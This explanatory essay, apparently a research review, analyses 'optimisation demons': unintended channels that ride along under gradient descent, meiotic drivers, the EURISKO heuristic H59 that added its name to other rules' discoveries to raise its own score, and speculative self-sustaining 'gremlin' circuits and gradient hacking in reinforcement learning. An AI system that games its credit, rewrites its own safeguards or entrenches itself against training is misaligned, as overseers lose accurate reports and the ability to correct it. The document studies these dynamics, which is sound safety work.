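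Some passengers also improve their own chances of spreading. *Mutator dynamics in sexual and asexual experimental populations of yeast* followed a variant that raises the mutation rate. The variant gave its carriers no advantage of its own that could explain its spread, yet it rose substantially in every asexual population with two sets of chromosomes, apparently because it was inherited along with favourable mutations. In the sexual populations it declined almost steadily. The variant is a little closer to an active demon than a passive passenger is, because raising the mutation rate makes a favourable mutation more likely to turn up next to it.

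The comparison with neural networks has limits. *Selection As Noisy Channel*, a post that recasts natural selection in terms of information, leaves the match with gradient descent as work in progress. One difference is that a gene can spread along with a useful neighbour, because offspring inherit long stretches of chromosome together, whereas gradient descent doesn't change a parameter that has no effect on the loss, however close it sits to a useful one. In a neural network, a channel has to share parameters with the favoured channel to be selected along with it. Wentworth's neurons do this, so they resemble a single gene with two effects (pleiotropy), which recombination can't separate, more than they resemble two neighbouring genes.

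### Two channels that share a weight

The smallest network in which this can happen has three weights. As an illustration, let a signal pass through a shared weight w and then split, with one branch going through a weight u and the other through a weight v. The strength of the intended channel is C = wu, and the strength of the unintended one is D = wv. Training is meant to bring C to 1, so the loss is

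L = (1 − wu)²

D does not appear in the loss. Let w start at 0.1 and both u and v at 0.5, so that C and D both start at 0.05. The gradient has three entries:

- for w: −2(1 − wu)u = −2 × 0.95 × 0.5 = −0.95
- for u: −2(1 − wu)w = −2 × 0.95 × 0.1 = −0.19
- for v: 0

With a step size of 0.1, w rises to 0.195 and u to 0.519, while v stays where it is. C is now 0.195 × 0.519, or about 0.101. D is 0.195 × 0.5, or about 0.098. So a single step has doubled the intended channel and almost doubled the unintended one. Further steps give these values:

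| Steps | w | u | v | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0.500 | 0.5 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 0.195 | 0.519 | 0.5 | 0.101 | 0.098 |
| 5 | 0.565 | 0.726 | 0.5 | 0.410 | 0.282 |
| 10 | 0.880 | 0.988 | 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.440 |
| End of training | 0.951 | 1.051 | 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.476 |

D ends up more than nine times as strong as it started, and it stays there. Once C reaches 1 the gradient is zero, so nothing in this loss will ever remove D. (A cost on large weights would change that.)

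A passive free ride is limited because the weight v never changes. Training strengthens the shared part, but how much D gains from this depends on v. D would have stayed at zero if v had started at zero, and it would have stayed at 0.05 if each channel had had its own first weight.

### The general rule

The same calculation works for any number of parameters. Write ∇C for the gradient of C and ∇D for the gradient of D. Suppose the loss depends on the parameters only through C, so that L = f(C). By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss is f′(C)∇C, and a step of size η changes the parameters by −η f′(C)∇C. For a small step, the change in D is the inner product of this change with ∇D, which means multiplying matching entries and adding them up:

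ΔD ≈ −η f′(C) (∇C · ∇D)

If the loss falls as C gets stronger, f′(C) is negative. D then grows when ∇C · ∇D is positive, shrinks when it is negative, and does not change, to first order, when it is zero.

In the example, with the parameters in the order w, u, v, ∇C is (0.5, 0.1, 0) and ∇D is (0.5, 0, 0.1). Their inner product is 0.25 and f′(C) is −1.9, so by the rule D should grow by 0.1 × 1.9 × 0.25 = 0.0475, which is exactly how much it grows. By the same rule, C should grow by 0.0494, but it actually grows by 0.0512. The small difference arises because w and u both change, and a first-order rule leaves out the product of their changes.

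Researchers use this kind of inner product to study how learning about one thing affects another. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) uses products of gradients to measure how strongly training on one input changes a network's prediction on a different input. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies a similar formula to language models that refuse too many requests, and writes out the leftover term, which shrinks with the square of the step size. The algebra is the same here, except that C and D are the strengths of two internal channels rather than a network's outputs on two inputs.

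### Wentworth's derivative

Wentworth had a rough idea for measuring free rides, using some kind of "derivative" of the intended channel's strength with respect to the strength of the unintended channel or demon, perhaps averaged over typical parameter values. If this derivative is negative, selection for the intended channel shouldn't select the demon. He did not yet know how to make the idea precise, but thought it seemed a useful open problem.

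"The derivative of C with respect to D" has no fixed meaning in a network, because there are many ways to make D stronger. In the three-weight example, raising v strengthens D and leaves C unchanged, whereas raising w strengthens both. The derivative therefore depends on the direction in which the weights move, and gradient descent supplies one. Along that direction, D changes by (∇C · ∇D) ÷ |∇C|² for each unit of change in C. At the start of the example this is 0.25 ÷ 0.26, or about 0.96. Wentworth's derivative is the other way round, with C changing per unit of D. Moving along ∇D instead gives (∇C · ∇D) ÷ |∇D|², which has the same sign because the inner product is the same.

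The inner product is therefore a natural candidate for his criterion, and some pairs of channels would pass, including those that compete for a limited resource. Suppose a position in a transformer divides its attention between two tokens. The two attention weights must sum to one, so if one channel's strength is a, the other's is 1 − a, and strengthening the first weakens the second by the same amount.

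Wentworth also hoped for a proof that, with the right criterion, optimising a system that meets it amplifies only the internal channels that match abstractions in the environment. That would rule out demons, or at least those that pass information over long distances inside the system.

A weak theorem of this kind follows directly from the rule. If the loss depends only on C and falls as C rises, and if ∇C · ∇D is never positive along the path that training takes, then with small enough steps D never grows. But the obvious way to check that the dot product is never positive along the path is to train the network, and anyone who does that could measure D directly. A useful theorem would need a condition that people can check in advance, from the architecture or the untrained network.

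### Why the test isn't usable yet

Taking the derivative of a channel's strength requires a measure of strength. Mutual information is unsuitable because, by Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem, it is at its maximum both before and after training, so its derivative is zero whatever training does.

The gain of a channel (wu or wv in the example) is easier to work with but has its own problem. If v starts at −0.5 instead of 0.5, D begins at −0.05 and the first step takes it to about −0.098. The inner product is now negative, so the channel passes the test, even though its inverted signal is nearly twice as strong as before the step. Measuring strength by the square of the gain fixes this, because the inner product becomes 4w²u²v², which can never be negative, and the same network then fails the test.

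Even with an agreed measure, the sign of the inner product of ∇C and ∇D can change during training. Suppose w starts at 0.5, u at −0.1 and v at 0.5. The inner product is uv, which starts at −0.05, and the first step weakens D from 0.25 to 0.24. But the same step pushes u just above zero, which makes uv positive, and D then more than doubles to about 0.52 by the end of training. A researcher who ran the test only at the start would have wrongly expected D to shrink.

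In one case the sign would stay fixed, so one test at the start would be enough for the whole of training. According to *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths* (2022), the gradient products between inputs stay almost constant in very wide networks with suitable starting weights and very small learning rates. *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems* (2025) gives the underlying result for regression problems as the width goes to infinity. But individual weights hardly move in this limit, so it leaves out much of the process Wentworth's argument is about, in which a network builds new internal channels. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* uses a weaker assumption, that inputs keep roughly the same ranking of influence on one another during training. That might be enough to make a test useful, but nobody has shown that the assumption holds for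 internal channels.

Wentworth's suggestion of averaging over typical parameter values doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose w again starts at 0.1, and u and v are each 0.5 or −0.5, with all four combinations equally likely. The inner product is 0.25 in two of the cases and −0.25 in the other two, so the average is zero. Yet training from any of the four takes D to about 0.48 in size. The average can also be negative even when things go badly wrong in a small region. If the derivative is −1 for 99% of parameter values and +20 for the rest, it averages about −0.8. But training doesn't choose parameter values at random, so it could still lead into the other 1%.

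The rule above applies to plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with methods such as Adam, which scale each parameter's step separately and so can change whether D grows. Suppose ∇C is (1, 1) and ∇D is (1, −0.5). Their inner product is 0.5, so D grows under plain gradient descent. If the optimiser makes the first parameter's steps ten times smaller, the weighted sum is 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4, and D shrinks.

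The hardest problem may be that somebody has to specify D, and an unintended channel is, almost by definition, one that nobody thought to list. A model that reads 1,024 tokens has more than 500,000 pairs of token positions, and a channel can also depend on combinations of positions, as with the two coins that a network has to compare. You could test a thousand candidates, find a negative derivative for each, and still know nothing about the next one.

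Requiring the derivative to be negative for every possible D doesn't solve this either. If D is a second copy of C that depends on the parameters in the same way, the inner product is |∇C|², which is positive unless C has no slope, so every system would fail. The hoped-for theorem therefore needs a prior definition of which channels count as unintended. Wentworth would presumably count those that match no abstraction in the environment, but then the theorem also needs a precise definition of a match.

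### Whether scarcity makes free rides rare

Bushnaq's reply, that whatever makes channels scarce should also make free rides uncommon, holds for the reason he gave when an unintended channel D shares only one relay with C. Suppose again that C is a chain of ten relays, each with a gain of 0.1, and that D has ten such relays too. Training C to full strength raises the shared relay's gain from 0.1 to 1, but D's other nine relays stay at 0.1. D's total gain therefore rises only from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁹, which is still negligible.

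Now suppose D shares its first nine relays with C and branches off only at the last one. Training C opens all nine, which raises D from 10⁻¹⁰ to 0.1, a billionfold increase, although D's own relay hasn't changed.

Counting in bits gives the same result. Once selection has built C, a channel that shares nine of C's relays needs only the last 5 of its 50 bits, and a random relay supplies them one time in 32. If a few dozen random relays branch off the end of the route, one of them will probably work by chance. So scarcity makes an unintended channel unlikely to form *on its own*, but it does much less to stop one from branching off a long channel that selection has already built, which is how the gossip got across Montana.

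How common free rides are would then depend on how much different channels overlap. In a transformer, every component reads from and writes to the same skip-connection pathway, so a fair amount of overlap seems likely. The actual amount of coupling still needs to be measured in real models.

### Later attempts at a precise criterion

Nobody appears to have published the proof that Wentworth hoped for. The closest formal analogue of his derivative comes from work on a different problem at Timaeus, an AI safety organisation. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) wanted to find out what the parts of a network do from how they respond to small changes in the training data.

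They define the *susceptibility* of a component, such as an attention head (one of the units that carry out attention). Take some quantity φ that describes the component, and average it over many settings of the weights, with more weight on settings that predict well. Then shift the training data slightly, for example towards computer code. The susceptibility is the rate at which the average of φ changes, and up to a scaling factor it has a convenient form:

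susceptibility = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

Here ΔL is the change in loss caused by the data shift. The covariance is taken over the original data mixture's distribution over weights, so the network doesn't need to be retrained. Baker and colleagues defined φ as the amount by which the loss rises when only that component's weights vary. They let the weights wander randomly near their trained values, recorded φ and ΔL along the way, and calculated their covariance.

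They tried this on a small transformer with two layers of eight heads each, recording each head's responses to many tokens. In each layer, one pattern accounted for nearly all the variation (95% in the first and 99% in the second). By this measure, a change in the data mostly moves the heads of a layer together in fixed proportions.

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, reverse the method to choose training data that would produce a desired change inside the network. They arrange the susceptibilities in a matrix and split it into modes, each pairing a pattern in the data with a direction across the components. Adding more of that pattern to the data moves all the components along that direction at once, so the mathematics couples the components.

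Wang and Murfet's test case was the induction circuit, a group of heads that continues repeated sequences. If "Jane Doe" appeared earlier in a text, the circuit raises the probability of "Doe" after the next "Jane". The circuit corresponds to the second-strongest mode, which accounted for less than 2% of the variation in either layer in the earlier work. But when they gave more weight to the tokens paired with the circuit, it formed sooner, and when they gave those tokens less weight, it formed later or not at all. Two components can therefore respond almost identically to most changes in the data and still be steered separately to some extent.

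The matrix also identifies changes that no reweighting of the available data can produce. If the row for D is a fixed multiple of the row for C, then, to first order, any reweighting that moves C moves D in proportion, so it can't strengthen either one alone. This is very close to Wentworth's case of two channels that form only together, but people can estimate this relationship for an actual network, which they can't do with his derivative.

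This still falls short of the test Wentworth wanted. Baker and colleagues' φ describes how a component's weights affect the loss, not how much information passes through the component. The researcher also has to choose the components in advance, so a channel spread thinly over many heads could be missed. And a susceptibility describes an average over weights near the current ones, whereas Wentworth asks what further training will do. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) draws this distinction when it compares susceptibilities with its own method. Wang and Murfet acknowledge that it remains a hypothesis that gradient descent finds the solutions their averages favour, although they count their successful interventions as further evidence for it.

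## Subsystems that respond to selection and attach themselves to what it favours

In the three-weight network, the unintended channel grew only because it happened to share a weight with the intended one. The demon in *Scarce Channels and Abstraction Coupling* doesn't depend on this kind of luck, because it can "notice" what selection favours. Noticing could mean at least three things, which need very different amounts of machinery:

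- Blind competition: a subsystem exists in many variants, and the ones that happen to have a tie to something favoured persist or multiply. No variant reacts to anything.
- A reacting mechanism: some part of the subsystem behaves differently depending on a signal of what selection favours, such as a score. It doesn't have to represent what the signal means.
- A model of the training process: the subsystem represents how selection works, and acts partly for the effect on selection.

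The shipping firm's dispatcher has a model, since he knows about the annual review and plans around it. An accounting program that charges its licence fee to whichever route earned the most last year would be a reacting mechanism, because it needs no concept of a review to ensure that its fee never falls on a route that is about to close.

Blind competition could work even on the depot cats. Suppose that some families of cats live by the busy loading bays and others in quiet sheds, that kittens settle where their mothers did, and that each new depot takes its kittens from an existing one. If the firm keeps closing quiet depots, after some decades most of its cats will come from loading-bay families. The population will have responded to the firm's profits, even though no individual cat did. A single round of closures would only have filtered the cats. With repeated copying and differences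 that offspring inherit, ties to what selection favours can improve over time, which is how living things got their other adaptations. It seems right to count that as a response to selection.

### Competition to steer a search

A neural network in training has only one current setting of its parameters, so it isn't obvious what could compete. Wentworth's fable of a rolling ball in *Demons in Imperfect Search* suggests an answer. Sometimes two bumps push the ball in different directions, and it goes with one and leaves the other behind. If bumps that have steered the ball strongly tend to keep doing so, the ball will spend more and more of its journey beside strong bumps. The bumps become walls, the path between them narrows and flattens, and the ball slows to a crawl, unable to reach much lower ground nearby.

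The loop needs a search that uses only local information, and patterns in the landscape that affect where the search goes next. The patterns compete because the search can follow only one of them at a time. The patterns that best steer the search win, whether or not they lower the loss, so a second optimisation process with its own objective appears inside the first.

One reader complained that the fable doesn't explain how a bump could reshape a hill. Wentworth reworded it but said it was hard to be concrete without a mathematical description, which he didn't have. Much of his argument therefore depends on his examples. In one, a chemical system tends to move towards states with less free energy (energy that can do work), but barriers hold it back. Some early chemicals happened to raise or lower barriers in ways that produced more copies of themselves, and more copies had a stronger effect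 on the barriers. The second process here is biological evolution. In the company example, managers choose actions that make them look good, and some of those actions change how the company evaluates managers, which makes it even easier to look good. A reader added the example of politicians who protect the voting rules that put them in office.

The early chemicals are an example of blind competition. The managers and politicians have models of the process that selects them, but they are people, so they are weak evidence about what a circuit could do.

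Wentworth also claimed that the second process consistently opposes the first. In his chemical example, living things hold on to free energy that would otherwise run down. This claim seems too strong for a demon that attaches itself to something useful. The dispatcher's interests differ from the firm's, but he needs the route to stay profitable.

Another reader asked how this differs from an ordinary local minimum, such as a crater where the ball gets stuck. Wentworth answered that the shapes needn't differ, and that the difference is whether there is a selection process in which patterns compete and the better steerers win. As the reader put it, a search that is merely vulnerable to local minima stops at the first one big enough to hold it, whereas the search in the fable systematically ends up with the walls that steer best. To recognise a demon by this test, you have to know how the search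 got where it did and what else it might have followed, not just the shape of the landscape.

Wentworth thought that demons also need a landscape with some regularity. If the landscape is noise, the terrain in one place doesn't help predict the terrain further on, so a bump that steers well now is no more likely than any other to steer well later. He didn't know how to quantify the regularity required.

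One objection is that methods for escaping local minima already exist, such as simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse position to get out of one. Wentworth expected any imperfect search to have the same weakness in some form, and pointed out that simulated annealing is modelled on physical systems like the one in his chemical example. Another objection is that a training run has no resources for a subsystem to steal. A parasite gets stronger by taking energy from its host, but a computer search that goes astray only wastes time, and its operators can go back to a saved copy.

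### Growing a demon on sixteen patterns of hills

*Tessellating Hills* describes an attempt to produce such a loop in a landscape simple enough to write on one line:

L(x) = −x₀ + ε [x₁·splotch₁(x) + x₂·splotch₂(x) + … + x₁₆·splotch₁₆(x)]

The term −x₀ lowers the loss by 1 for each unit increase in x₀. Each splotch is a pattern of hills made by adding five random waves, and it repeats every 2π in every direction. The constant ε is 0.0025.

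The search can move along the coordinate x₇, which also sets the height of the seventh pattern's hills. At x₇ = 0 those hills vanish. At x₇ = 20π, or about 63, the formula scales them by 0.0025 × 63, or about 0.16. Suppose the pattern contains a slanting ridge that turns some of the search's motion along x₀ into motion along x₇. As x₇ grows, the ridge gets higher and turns more of the motion. The other 15 side coordinates work in the same way, so patterns that deflect the search toward higher values of their own coordinates should outgrow those that don't.

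The search starts with every coordinate at zero, where there are no hills. Each step moves it 0.2 units down the steepest slope and adds a random kick of about the same size. The published run lasted 5,000 steps. For roughly the first 2,500, x₀ rose steadily and the side coordinates wandered. Then a self-reinforcing combination of patterns took hold and grew rapidly until about step 3,500, when its growth slowed. At around step 4,000 the search got stuck in a local valley, and x₀ stopped rising.

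A rough calculation from the settings suggests that something other than the random kicks pushed the search sideways. The search stops only where the slope of the hills along x₀ cancels the main slope of 1. On a typical stretch of hillside, this happens about 125 units from zero in the side directions, though on steeper stretches it would happen closer to zero. The random kicks alone would carry the search only about 12 units in 4,000 steps.

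This leaves open whether patterns competed. One reader reran the model with a single side coordinate and ε raised to 0.1 so that the landscape would fit in a three-dimensional plot. The search still got trapped. This worried the model's author, because a single side coordinate has only one pattern, which has nothing to compete with. The author then tried other random landscapes, found some where no trap formed, and concluded that selection was probably still at work.

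The reader wasn't convinced. The ridges in the author's counterexample happened to run exactly at right angles to x₀, which becomes far less likely as dimensions are added, and even then progress slowed sharply after about 15,000 steps. The reader proposed a simpler explanation, that the search gets stuck on the first slanting ridge it meets.

Snagging seems the better explanation of the one-coordinate runs. Some landscapes trap the search and others don't, but this difference between landscapes isn't evidence of competition within one. There could still be competition with 16 patterns. To test this, someone could run each pattern alone, measure how fast it grows, and check whether the pattern that takes over in the joint run is the strongest or just the earliest. Nobody in the discussion did this.

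The result might also depend on the number of dimensions, because a search with more dimensions has more ways to escape a local minimum. A rerun with 1,000 side coordinates and 10,000 steps appeared to be heading for a minimum, but the person who ran it wasn't sure whether the settings still made sense at that scale.

Even if competition did occur, the formula supplied the feedback. Another reader asked why natural search problems should have directions that strengthen the patterns that push along them. The reader suggested that this could happen by chance, or because the patterns are smart enough to sense which directions strengthen them. The author agreed that the model was "pretty contrived" and is little help in judging how common demons are. It shows that plain gradient descent can run into a self-reinforcing trap in a landscape where nothing senses anything, so it is at most a case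 of blind competition.

### Genes that bias their own inheritance

Most animals and plants carry two copies of each chromosome and pass on one. Which variant of a gene a child gets is normally a fair coin toss. A meiotic driver is a piece of DNA that loads the coin. (Meiosis is the cell division that produces eggs and sperm.)

Let k be the fraction of a carrier's offspring that inherit the driver, and let s be the fraction of offspring that carrying it costs. In a population of steady size, each parent has two offspring on average. While the driver is rare, almost every carrier has a single copy, has 2(1 − s) offspring, and passes the driver to a fraction k of them. Each copy therefore leaves this many copies in the next generation:

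2k(1 − s)

The driver spreads if 2k(1 − s) exceeds 1. With k = 0.95 and s = 0.3, the value is 2 × 0.95 × 0.7 = 1.33. Carriers lose 30% of their offspring, but the driver still becomes a third more common every generation. After ten generations it is about 17 times as common. A gene that did the same harm but had the usual 50% chance of being passed on would become 30% less common each generation. At k = 0.95, the driver can spread even if carriers lose up to 47% of their offspring.

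Madgwick and Wolf (2021), in *Evolutionary robustness of killer meiotic drives*, give the same condition as (1 + e)(1 − s) > 1, where e is the transmission advantage and k = (1 + e)/2. Their fuller version also covers drivers that reduce fitness mainly in individuals with two copies. If a single copy is harmless, any transmission advantage lets the driver spread into the population, however much two copies reduce fitness.

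The simple formula assumes the driver works in both sexes. If it works only in males but lowers fitness in both sexes, k is the average of 0.95 and 0.5, and the same example gives 1.45 × 0.7 = 1.015, so the driver gains only 1.5% a generation.

Many drivers get their advantage by killing rival sperm or spores. In a poison-antidote system, the driver produces a poison that spreads to neighbouring cells and an antidote that stays in the cell that made it, so only cells without the driver die. But killing rivals doesn't by itself create more copies of the driver. *Diverse mating phenotypes impact the spread of wtf meiotic drivers* uses measurements of a fission yeast driver that destroys nearly half of a carrier's spores and is present in 98% of the survivors, which leaves carriers with a fitness of 0.51. The formula gives 2 × 0.98 × 0.51 = 0.9996, almost exactly break-even. The driver gains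 only by removing competitors from the population, which hardly matters while it is rare. If mating is random, a driver with these values goes from 5% to about 5.2% in one generation. An animal that produces far more sperm than it needs presumably loses less fertility when half of them die.

*The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive* (Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues, 2026) reviews drivers in plants, insects, mammals and fungi. Male house mice with one copy of the t-haplotype, a large block of linked genes, pass it to 90–100% of their offspring. Some of its products impair the swimming of all the male's sperm, and another, which stays inside the sperm that carry the block, partly restores their swimming. Mice with two copies die or are sterile, depending on the version, and up to about 30% of the mice in a population carry it. A driver in maize works without killing anything, by moving quickly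 to the end of the dividing cell from which the egg will form. When the mother plant is a carrier, roughly 70–83% of her seeds inherit the driver.

A driver can fail to spread if it does too much harm. *Modeling the Evolution of Female Meiotic Drive in Maize* found that the maize driver could invade for only about 6% of randomly chosen parameter values, because a large reduction in the fitness of the seeds, the pollen or the growing plant was enough to keep it out. When all these reductions were below 10%, it invaded in about 86.5% of cases. According to *Selfish genetic elements*, virtually every known driver has some harmful effect that opposes its spread. Without one, a driver would take over completely, leaving no fair variant to reveal the bias. Geneticists can therefore miss the most successful drivers, and Presgraves and colleagues expect drive to be more common than people suppose.

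Wentworth's own genetic example was a gene that biases its carriers towards having sons until the species dies out. A reader doubted this, because as females become scarce, each daughter leaves more descendants and selection should act against the gene. The reader then found the exception, a gene on the Y chromosome. Only males carry a Y, so daughters never pass the gene on, however many descendants they leave.

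Drivers are the best evidence that Wentworth's second optimisation process can exist. The mouse t-haplotype contains at least four driving genes that evolved independently, and five inversions (reversed stretches of chromosome) that stop recombination from separating them. Presgraves and colleagues also describe a driver in fruit flies. Its relatives have multiplied to between 5 and 12 copies on the X chromosome in each of three closely related species, but are absent from species outside the group. So variants have competed over how well they bias inheritance, and the machinery for this has grown more elaborate. Madgwick and Wolf report that the t-haplotype has lasted more than two million years, although other genes often evolve ways to suppress drivers.

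Despite its machinery, a driver is a case of blind competition. The poison harms cells that lack the antidote, but nothing in the system detects how many offspring the animal is having. Unlike a hitch-hiking gene, a driver needs no useful neighbour. It can spread even while its carriers do worse than everybody else, because it interferes with the random choice of which gene version is passed on. Gradient descent makes no random choice between two versions of a parameter, so a circuit can't gain an advantage in quite this way.

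### The rule that signed other rules' discoveries

Part of EURISKO, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat conceived in 1976, reacted to a signal of success. EURISKO used heuristics, rules of thumb of the form "if this, try that", to look for new concepts in fields such as number theory, chip design and fleet design for a war game. The heuristics were themselves concepts in the program, so EURISKO could generate new ones, record how well they did, and delete the bad ones.

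Each concept had a slot called Worth, which held a score. The journalist George Johnson gives the maximum as 1,000 and says the program cut one weapon's Worth from 500 to 100 after discovering how easily armour stopped it. Another slot named the concept's creator, which was always Lenat at first but later was more and more often a heuristic. In a log of one run, Lenat (1981) recorded a task with a note crediting a heuristic named H7.

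Lenat (1983), in *EURISKO*, describes a heuristic called H59, one of the first the program created. Its Worth quickly rose to nearly 999, which he says was the highest possible. He and his colleagues couldn't see why it scored so well, so they watched it run and found that whenever the program made a new conjecture with high Worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

H59 is a reacting mechanism because it checked for a signal of success and attached itself to whatever had produced that signal. It fits the definition of an optimisation demon better than anything in *Tessellating Hills* does. The rule had only one test and one action, and it did not need to represent what credit was for.

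The trick was hard to prevent because any rule could change EURISKO's code, including any safeguards the researchers added. They finally moved a small part of the code to a protected level that the rest of the system couldn't modify. Another strange heuristic was to remove all machine-made heuristics because they were terrible. EURISKO happened to apply this heuristic to itself early on, which removed it.

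The reader who brought EURISKO into the discussion of Wentworth's fable later doubted that H59 was a demon in the fable's sense. They bet that the program, left running forever, would have stayed stuck with rules that credit themselves, and that nothing better at the game would have replaced them. If so, H59 responded to selection but was only a local optimum, with no second search behind it. Lenat's account doesn't settle this, since he describes one such rule and no rivals. The bet may now be testable, because *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* reports that the program's files turned up in Stanford's archives after his death and that someone has run it with almost no changes.

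A neural network has no slot where a circuit could enter its own name to get credit, because gradient descent computes credit outside the network. The closest equivalent to the opportunity H59 had is training that assigns credit less precisely.

### Gremlins and the credit for a good answer

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes several answers to a problem, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call the training on-policy if the model trains on answers it wrote itself. In on-policy training, a circuit that influences the model's outputs also influences its training data.

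*Demons, Simulators and Gremlins* (2025) builds a hypothesis on this, which its author calls "basically unfounded". When a model is trained to write code, a high-scoring answer contains good code, earlier tokens that led the model to write that code, and still earlier tokens that led to those. Training strengthens the circuits behind all of them. Some clusters of circuits, called gremlins, might therefore come to favour tokens that keep them active and give them more influence over later tokens. The author expects gremlins to get better at this with more training and longer answers. The argument is much weaker if the training text comes from a person or another model, because that text has no reason to contain cues that activate this model's circuits.

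The idea started from an impression that Anthropic's Claude 4 models had lost some of the character of the Claude 3 models. The author guessed that a coding gremlin had overpowered the friendly persona created by earlier training. This impression is hardly evidence, since the developer could have changed many other things between the two generations.

As described, a gremlin would arise by blind competition among circuits. It would react to the text so far, which doesn't show what training favours because the score normally arrives only after the answer is finished. The author speculates in a footnote that gremlins might learn within a single answer to suppress other circuits more effectively. To act on selection itself, a gremlin would need some model of how the scores change the network. This hypothesis is called gradient hacking.

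The way training assigns credit is a weak point in the argument. In the simplest method, each token in an answer becomes more or less likely in proportion to the answer's score minus the average score. A good answer therefore reinforces everything that helped produce it, useful or not, but the useless parts are also active in bad answers, which weaken them.

Suppose a model writes 400 answers, and half of them open with "Well", which has no effect on quality. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and half are right, so the average score is 0.5. About 100 right answers open with "Well", and each pushes the word up by 0.5. About 100 wrong answers also open with it, and each pushes it down by 0.5, so the pushes cancel. Now suppose "Well" does slight harm, so that only 90 of the 200 answers that use it are right, compared with 110 of the other 200. The pushes on "Well" then total 45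 up and 55 down, and the model learns to drop it.

In policy-gradient training, staying active for longer doesn't help a subsystem. A circuit that keeps itself active for a thousand tokens is involved in the updates from all of them, but if its answers score below average, those updates mostly weaken it. On average, the training follows the gradient of the expected score, which already includes all of the circuit's effects on later tokens.

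A reader of the gremlin post asked for this sort of mathematics, to find out whether a model without gremlins could ever be unstable, so that a gremlin forms and keeps itself active while slightly lowering expected reward. In the simplest case it could not, because a rare gremlin that lowers the score shrinks, at least on average. A meiotic driver, by contrast, can invade a population even when it reduces its carriers' offspring by 30%.

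A gremlin that has already taken over is harder to remove. Suppose a model uses the gremlin's style with probability p, and that style scores 0.5 on average while the alternative scores 0.6. The average push against the gremlin, measured on the log-odds of p, is 0.1 × p(1 − p). This is 0.025 at p = 0.5 and about 0.0001 at p = 0.999, which is 250 times weaker. At p = 0.999, there is also a 98% chance that every answer in a batch of 16 uses the gremlin's style, which leaves no alternative to compare it with. This is the closest that reinforcement learning comes to the walls in Wentworth's fable, since the better alternative exists but the model almost never produces it. But a gremlin would have needed some other advantage to reach that position, such as sharing parameters with a useful circuit.

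It might also benefit from flaws in the method. Real batches are small, so the pushes on "Well" don't cancel exactly, and developers' algorithms differ from the simple one. Experiments with random rewards show how much such flaws can matter. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the subject, reports that training with random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, by 21.4 points on the MATH-500 problem set, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. By the cancellation argument, random rewards should teach the model nothing on average, because a reward that doesn't depend on the answer can't favour any behaviour.

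One proposed explanation is clipping, a limit that many algorithms place on how far an update can raise a token's probability relative to its old value. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 80% can rise to 96%, while one at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes how this might amplify whatever the model was already likely to write, which for Qwen included code-style solutions to problems. Such a bias would also strengthen an established gremlin.

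This explanation is disputed. Other researchers calculate that the bias is too small to matter, and *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) notes that some runs did well without any clipping. Qwen may also have seen the test beforehand. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. The gains largely vanished on a newer set of problems, and other model families improved little or got worse. *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open. A gremlin depends on reinforcement learning strengthening habits that the reward never picked out, and the gains, if they are real, show that this can happen. None of these studies looked for a circuit that keeps itself active.

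The gremlin post proposes a direct test, which is to remove a feature at one point in a text and see what happens later. Researchers can do this with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal state down into many separate features. For most features the effect should fade within a few tokens, but for part of a gremlin it should last. The post predicts that removing such a feature would make it more common later, which is puzzling, since removing something that sustains itself ought to make it rarer. If models had more features with lasting effects after reinforcement learning, the author would count that as some evidence for gremlins.

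Finding that code-writing features keep themselves active during a long program would be weak evidence of a demon, because those features help the model write the rest of the program. A more convincing result would be a feature that keeps itself active and that training strengthens even though it lowers the model's score. The post reports no results of either kind.

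## How a demon could pass information over long internal distances

A subsystem of a neural network that exchanges information only with its neighbours has little to respond to and little to affect. If it can connect one input with a much later one, or an old intermediate result with what the network is about to write, it can influence the whole system. H59, a rule in EURISKO, had this kind of access because it could reach the records of other rules' discoveries.

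The proof Wentworth hoped for in *Scarce Channels and Abstraction Coupling* might rule out only the demons that pass information over long internal distances. Local demons would remain, and they can be harmful. A meiotic driver's poison reaches only neighbouring cells, but drivers still spread through populations. Similarly, a small circuit next to a network's output could affect every answer without sending information over a long distance.

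### Private and shared routes

Suppose a signal has to cross ten relays, and each relay takes 3 bits of selection to set correctly. A subsystem with a private route needs 30 bits, so relays set at random would work about once in a billion tries. If selection has already built a route for some other purpose, the subsystem only has to connect its signal at each end, which takes 6 bits, or one try in 64. With a hundred relays, a private route would take 300 bits, but sharing an existing one would still take 6.

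These odds are for blind sampling, in which someone draws every setting at random, tests the result and throws it away if it fails. Gradient descent works differently because it can build on a half-finished route. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimated the chance that random starting weights would behave almost exactly like Pythia 31M, a small trained language model. It came to about one in 10^360,000,000, or 1.2 billion bits. Their method tends to underestimate such chances, but training still found a model that nobody could have found by guessing.

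The ratio between the two routes may still matter. According to the "volume hypothesis", training tends to find solutions that fill more of the space of possible weights. If so, a subsystem on a shared route has a 24-bit advantage, a factor of about 17 million, over the same subsystem on a private one. Scherlis and Belrose think the strongest version of the hypothesis is probably false for real networks but find weaker versions reasonable.

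The slopes also favour sharing. In the earlier chain of ten weak relays, gradient descent would bring the signal to half strength millions of times faster if eight of them already worked. But this assumes that the loss rewards the signal. If it doesn't, gradient descent doesn't favour building the two missing connections, and they have to come from the starting weights or from training for something else. The odds of one in 64 are therefore a better guide for an unrewarded signal than for a rewarded one.

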